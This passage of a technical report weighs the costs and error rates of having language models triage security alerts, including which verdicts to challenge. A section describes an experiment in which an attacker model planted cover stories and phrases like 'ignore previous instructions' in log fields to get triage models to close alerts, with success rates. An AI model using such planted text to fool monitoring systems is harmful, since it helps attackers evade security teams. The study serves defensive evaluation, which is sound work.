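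All of this detection work cost about $0.0001 a day in computing, while a single model call cost between $0.0008 and $0.009.

Canale then let a model close alerts. The test covered 73 attacks, 39 of which the detection stage had found. An attack counts as erased if the model closed every alert about it.

| Triage | False positives a day | Attacks still visible to analysts | Detected attacks erased |
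|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 32.7 | 39 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 22 | 17 |
| Flash-lite with closing rules | 7.3 | 28 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 27 | 12 |
| Gemini 4 with search tools | 9.3 | 30 | 9 |

The models removed about 90% of the false positives but also removed 31–44% of the detected attacks. No answer cited an event that wasn't in the records, so invented evidence wasn't the cause. Giving Gemini 4 search tools recovered three attacks but almost tripled its false positives.

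The closing rules let the model close an alert only if its confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9. They recovered six of the 17 attacks that flash-lite had erased, but added 4.6 false positives a day.

### Deciding in advance what the model may close

The complete pipeline kept those closing rules and made three other changes. Rare, severe signals, such as a program breaking out of its container, went straight to analysts. Each signal passed 40% of its weight to linked people, devices and services, so that an attack across several systems raised several alerts. Any alert with a risk of 0.9 or more went to an analyst without a model call.

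Canale ran this pipeline with Gemini 4 on three simulated two-day periods, then on three fresh ones generated after fixing the design.

| | First three periods | Three fresh periods |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 209 | 216 |
| Found by the detection stage | 127 | 128 |
| Dependent on the model's verdict | 25 | 23 |
| Erased by the model | 0 | 4 |
| Attacks that reached analysts | 61% | 57% |
| False positives a day, without → with the model | 17.8 → 5.8 | 20.0 → 5.8 |

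The fresh data matter because erasing none of 25 attacks is compatible with a true erasure rate of up to 11%. Over all six periods, Gemini 4 erased four of the 48 attacks that depended on it, or 8%.

This result doesn't mean that Gemini 4 became better at recognising attacks. In the first three periods of the complete pipeline, it closed 109 alerts in which it could see attack events, but this erased no attacks, because each one had another alert that it left open or never saw. In the simpler pipeline, it closed 21 such alerts and erased 12 attacks. If a successful attack costs $100,000, each wrongly closed alert cost an average of about $57,000 in the simpler pipeline and nothing in those three periods of the complete one.

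Better detection also helped more than any rule about the model. In one simulated period, Gemini 4 left 37% of the attacks visible with alerts from the simpler combining step and 67% with alerts from the linked one, with 3.3 false positives a day in both cases.

However, the detection stage is also where the pipeline failed most often. In the first three periods it missed 82 of the 209 attacks, and reasoning about alerts cannot recover an attack that never raised one. The detection rules had been tuned on 16 attack types. They found 88% of attacks of those types but only 17% (14 of 81) of attacks of the other ten types. On the fresh data they found 19% of the unfamiliar attacks. A SOC that is mainly worried about new kinds of attack would probably gain more from better detection than from a second opinion on the alerts it already has.

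Canale's pipelines found the simulated intruders only once within 100 false positives a day when run on real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory. Those records came from a single source, while the simulation had a complete set of logs. The simulated organisation suffered about 49 attacks a day, far more than a real one of its size, which makes wrong dismissals more common than normal. No experiment added a separate challenge, so the results show where errors occur but not how many a challenge would correct.

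### Raw events and grouped alerts

For an organisation of 200 people, running AIDA on each of Canale's 422,509 events would cost about $46,000 a day at GPT-4.1's prices and keep 62 workers busy around the clock. Running it on only the 85 alerts would cost about $9. Almost all events are harmless, so P(wrong) is also tiny for a single event. Ordinary code should therefore filter the events at this stage.

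Grouping related alerts before any model processes them reduces the cost further. If the running example's 10,000 alerts fell into 2,000 groups, AIDA would cost about $220 a day instead of $1,090, assuming a group took no more tokens to investigate than a single alert.

But a single wrong verdict on a group can close every alert about an attack. Canale's complete pipeline missed few attacks because the model judged each attack's alerts separately and some alerts bypassed the model. A SOC could keep much of that protection by investigating each group once but not automatically closing any group that contains an alert with a high risk score. It could also be quicker to challenge the dismissal of a large or varied group, since a mistake there could do more harm.

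### Proposed escalations

In ALERT-BENCH, AIDA's investigator proposed 261 escalations, of which 43 were wrong, and 986 dismissals, of which seven were wrong. All 31 of the review's corrections were to escalations and no case went to a second round, so leaving the dismissals unchallenged would have produced the same verdicts.

The investigator used 6,737 tokens per alert and the review added 30,251. Reviewing only the 261 escalations would also have cut the average from about 37,000 tokens per alert to about 13,000. In the running example, where attacks are rarer, the investigator would propose only 467 escalations a day, so the average would be about 8,200.

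The table applies ALERT-BENCH's error rates to the running example. Review costs are $15 per escalation, including correct ones.

| Procedure | Attack-related alerts caught (of 50) | False escalations | Model cost a day | Model and review cost a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 29.8 | 10 | $160 | $750 |
| AIDA's investigator alone | 48.4 | 419 | $220 | $7,220 |
| Investigator, all verdicts challenged | 48.4 | 117 | $1,180 | $3,660 |
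| Investigator, only dismissals challenged | 48.4 | 419 | $1,140 | $8,140 |
| Investigator, only escalations challenged | 48.4 | 117 | $260 | $2,740 |

Challenging only the escalations costs about $45 a day in tokens and saves roughly $4,500 in reviews, while challenging only the dismissals costs $920 and changes nothing.

Using AIDA instead of Direct-Prompt on every alert would cost about $136 per additional attack-related alert escalated. Tokens account for $50 of this and extra false escalations for $86. The figure of roughly $150 given earlier also includes the $15 review of the attack-related alert itself. Challenging only escalations would lower the $136 to about $91 by reducing the token cost to $5.

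These calculations have several weaknesses:

- The token counts come from a test on 300 alerts, and the error counts from the full 1,247. The investigator made fewer searches before escalating than before dismissing, so challenging an escalation may cost less than the average used here.
- A cost per alert isn't a cost per attack. AIDA's net gain of 84 alerts came entirely from two scans that Direct-Prompt had already reported dozens of times, so an analyst might have found both scans without it.
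- The critic and judge never overturned a correct escalation, but with 218 chances to do so, their true P(broken) could be as high as 1.4%.

That last uncertainty matters because the error the challenge would introduce is a missed attack. If P(broken) were 1.4%, the SOC would miss about one attack-related alert every day and a half, and the challenge would save money only if each missed alert cost less than about $6,800. If a missed alert costs $100,000, P(broken) has to be below about 0.09%. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 3,200 attack-related alerts with no wrong reversals, and the alerts would need to come from many different attacks.

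A SOC can reduce this risk by keeping reversed escalations in a separate list instead of closing them for good. The running example would produce about 300 of these a day. Having an analyst check a random tenth of them would cost $450, far less than the $4,500 saved.

### Proposed dismissals

Challenging dismissals is most useful when many of them are wrong, as the earlier critic example showed. Suppose again that the critic corrects half of the wrong verdicts and wrongly overturns 1% of the right ones, and that each challenge uses as many tokens as AIDA's review. The table shows how much a wrongly dismissed alert would have to cost for a challenge to pay for itself.

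| Procedure whose dismissals the critic challenges | Share of dismissals that are wrong | Break-even cost of a wrong dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| AIDA's investigator, running example | 0.016% | $3,000 |
| Direct-Prompt, running example | 0.2% | $260 |
| Gemini 4, Canale's simpler pipeline | about a third | $16 |

Canale's unusually high attack rate explains much of the result in the last row. Improving the first investigation might be cheaper than challenging its conclusions. AIDA's investigator cost about $53 a day more in tokens than Direct-Prompt and caught 19 more attack-related alerts, but AIDA still had to challenge escalations to keep false alarms under control.

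The assumption that a critic corrects half of the wrong dismissals is also generous, since AIDA's critic corrected none of seven. Seven cases are too few to rule out a true rate of about a third, but they don't support a higher one.

### The conflict between saving time and resisting deception

These calculations favour challenging escalations, but a cover story does harm by leading the model to dismiss an alert. If a planted note convinces the investigator that a stolen account is running an approved script, the alert is dismissed, and a challenge applied only to escalations will miss it.

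A critic might even help the attacker. When it reviews an escalation, it looks for a harmless explanation, and the attacker's planted cover story provides one. The critic could then dismiss an attack that the investigator had recognised. ALERT-BENCH had no planted explanations, so its record of no wrong reversals is little evidence of how often this would happen.

Canale used a second model as the attacker to measure how easily planted text could get an alert closed. The attacker model wrote text into fields such as command lines and requests for emergency access, received only the triage model's verdict, and tried again. Direct commands, such as "ignore previous instructions", almost never worked. Plausible stories, such as a program name that mentioned an approved debugging session, worked more often. The figures below leave out cases that the triage model had already closed without planted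 text.

| Triage model | Closed after one attempt | Closed after all attempts | With closing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-lite (27 cases) | 22% | 56% (eight attempts) | 30% |
| Gemini 4 (24 cases) | 17% | 17% (four attempts) | 8% |

The complete pipeline resisted the attacker better. The attacker tried to hide seven attacks and failed each time. It twice got Gemini 4 to close the targeted alert, but both times another alert remained that it couldn't write to.

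A SOC that challenges escalations to save time can also check some dismissals. Suppose that 5% of the investigator's dismissals in the running example, about 480 a day, rest on text that an attacker could have written. Looking up each claim in a protected record, such as the list of approved scripts, would add about $6 a day in tokens. If 5% of genuine claims were missing from the record, the lookups would also cause 24 false escalations a day, costing $360. At $10,000 per missed attack, the lookups would pay for themselves if they caught at least one attack every 27 days that would otherwise be missed. Challenging every dismissal with the critic from the previous example would cost about $2,350 a day.

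The same rule should apply to escalations, so that no reversal is based only on a field that the attacker can edit. A more cautious SOC could let the model escalate alerts but never dismiss them. A cover story could then never lead the model to dismiss an alert, but the SOC would lose most of the saving in analyst time.

### Automatic containment

A challenge before automatic containment is easy to justify. In the simulation described earlier, two of the 16 automatic actions a day were wrong, so P(wrong) was 12.5%. AIDA's challenge corrected 72% of wrong escalations. If a challenge corrected wrong containment actions at the same rate, it would prevent about 1.4 of them a day for less than $2 in tokens.

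The software can also make the new error less serious by passing the alert to an analyst, instead of closing it, when the challenge succeeds. A mistaken challenge would then delay containment, by about 20 minutes based on the medians in Canale's simulation, but it wouldn't dismiss the attack. That delay could still matter against a fast attacker, so a SOC may prefer to skip the challenge for severe signals on machines it can safely disconnect.

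Whether it is worth considering alternative explanations depends partly on the importance of the machine. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, an opinion article in the Russian trade press, Antipov (2026) points out that the same suspicious activity calls for different responses on an employee's laptop, a backup server and a payment system. Wrongly isolating the laptop inconveniences one person, while wrongly isolating the payment system can stop sales. A SOC could let software isolate laptops after an automated check of alternative explanations, but require a person's approval to isolate payment systems.

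### Sampled audits of closed alerts

Random checks of closed alerts rarely find attacks, but they are a good way to estimate P(wrong). In the running example, each attack-related alert found this way would cost roughly $95,000 in analyst time after triage by AIDA's investigator and a challenge to escalations, or $7,400 after triage by Direct-Prompt.

Showing with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of dismissals are wrong would cost $45,000, because an analyst would have to check about 3,000 of them and find no mistakes. A SOC that uses a cheap triage procedure can estimate the error rate for less by running a more thorough procedure on the sample. Running AIDA on 3,000 of Direct-Prompt's dismissals would cost about $330 in tokens, plus about $600 for analysts to review the alerts it flagged. On ALERT-BENCH, AIDA caught 86 of the 91 attack-related alerts that Direct-Prompt had dismissed.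 This kind of audit would work less well if the two procedures made the same mistakes, and a cover story might fool both.

Replaying known attacks avoids the problem of rarity. Canale recommends replaying labelled attack scenarios every night and keeping some attack types out of tuning. A SOC could estimate P(wrong) and P(corrected) together by recording which of these attacks the triage model dismisses and how many of those a challenge recovers. It would still need to randomly audit real alerts, because the replayed attacks cover only what someone thought to simulate.

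### Choosing which verdicts to challenge

A gate is a rule for deciding which alerts receive the extra reasoning. A good gate selects verdicts that are more likely to be wrong, more damaging if wrong, or easier to correct.

| Gate | Challenges a verdict when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detector conflict | detection tools disagree | tools can all be wrong in the same way |
| Asset value | a mistake would be expensive | attackers often start on unimportant machines |
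| Attacker-writable evidence | the verdict rests on text an attacker could have written | software must know who can edit each field |
| Model confidence | the model reports that it is unsure | models are often confident and wrong |

**Detector conflict.** Zhang measures conflict as 1 minus the largest share of detectors that support any one label. With four detectors, conflict is 0.25 when one disagrees with the other three and 0.5 when they split evenly. The gate calls the model when conflict exceeds 0.25, so one faulty detector can't trigger a call on its own. However, conflict is also 0.25 when three corrupted detectors disagree with an uncorrupted one, which is when help is most needed. The gate therefore also relies on the independent check described earlier. Many SOC alerts come from a single rule, so the gate has no other detectors to compare.

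**Asset value.** This gate follows from the decision rule, because C_old is larger for an important machine. With the break-even costs calculated above, a SOC could challenge the investigator's dismissals only where a wrong dismissal would cost more than $3,000. The gate needs an accurate inventory. An attacker may first enter through a low-value laptop, so a machine's assigned value should reflect what it can reach as well as what it stores. No study covered here tested asset value as a gate for extra reasoning.

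The **attacker-writable evidence** gate is the only one of the four aimed directly at cover stories. Software could label each field by who can change it, then check whether the alert would still be dismissed without the fields an outsider controls. The gate itself is untested, but Canale's full pipeline offers indirect support, since attacks survived through alerts that the attacker couldn't write to.

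**Model confidence** is the easiest gate to build, and the Google workflow described earlier uses it to decide which dismissals a person checks. The threshold should depend on the costs of the two errors. If a wrong action costs R times as much as an escalation, the model should act only when its confidence is above 1 − 1/R. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), which tested when language models hand a decision to a person, used a ratio of 4, which gives a threshold of 75%. A threshold of 90%, like Canale's, is right only if a missed attack costs ten times as much as a review, or $150 in the running example. If a missed attack costs $10,000, the model would have to be 99.85% sure before closing an alert.

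A model's stated confidence isn't accurate enough to decide which alerts need further analysis. *Act or Escalate?* found that most of the models it tested were either overconfident or underconfident. Canale reports Brier scores, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, of 0.25 for flash-lite and 0.18 for Gemini 4. Always answering "50%" would also score 0.25. Small models that Canale trained for triage stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a confidence threshold couldn't separate any of their verdicts.

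Other security tasks show the same problem. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (2026) found that three models were consistently overconfident that their code was secure, so some insecure code would pass a gate based on confidence. *Laya as a Typed Probabilistic Assessor* (2026) tested a model on simulated decisions, including security containment. Even after recalibration, the system missed the error target set in advance, and some of the security decisions it accepted with high confidence were wrong. *Escalate or Close* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which a model had a low average calibration error but still confidently labelled some attacks safe, and a confidence gate would leave those verdicts unchallenged.

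Confidence can still be useful alongside other rules. In Canale's complete pipeline, the closing rules overrode 72 of Gemini 4's closures and kept four attacks that the model would otherwise have erased. Reviewing all 72 at $15 each costs $270 per attack kept. The rules combined a confidence threshold with a limit on risk, so the result doesn't show how much the threshold contributed.

A separate critic's rating may be a better signal than the model's own confidence, since AIDA's critic gave high ratings only to the objections that led to reversals. But a SOC must run the critic to get this rating, so the SOC can use it to decide whether to call a judge but not whether to start the challenge.
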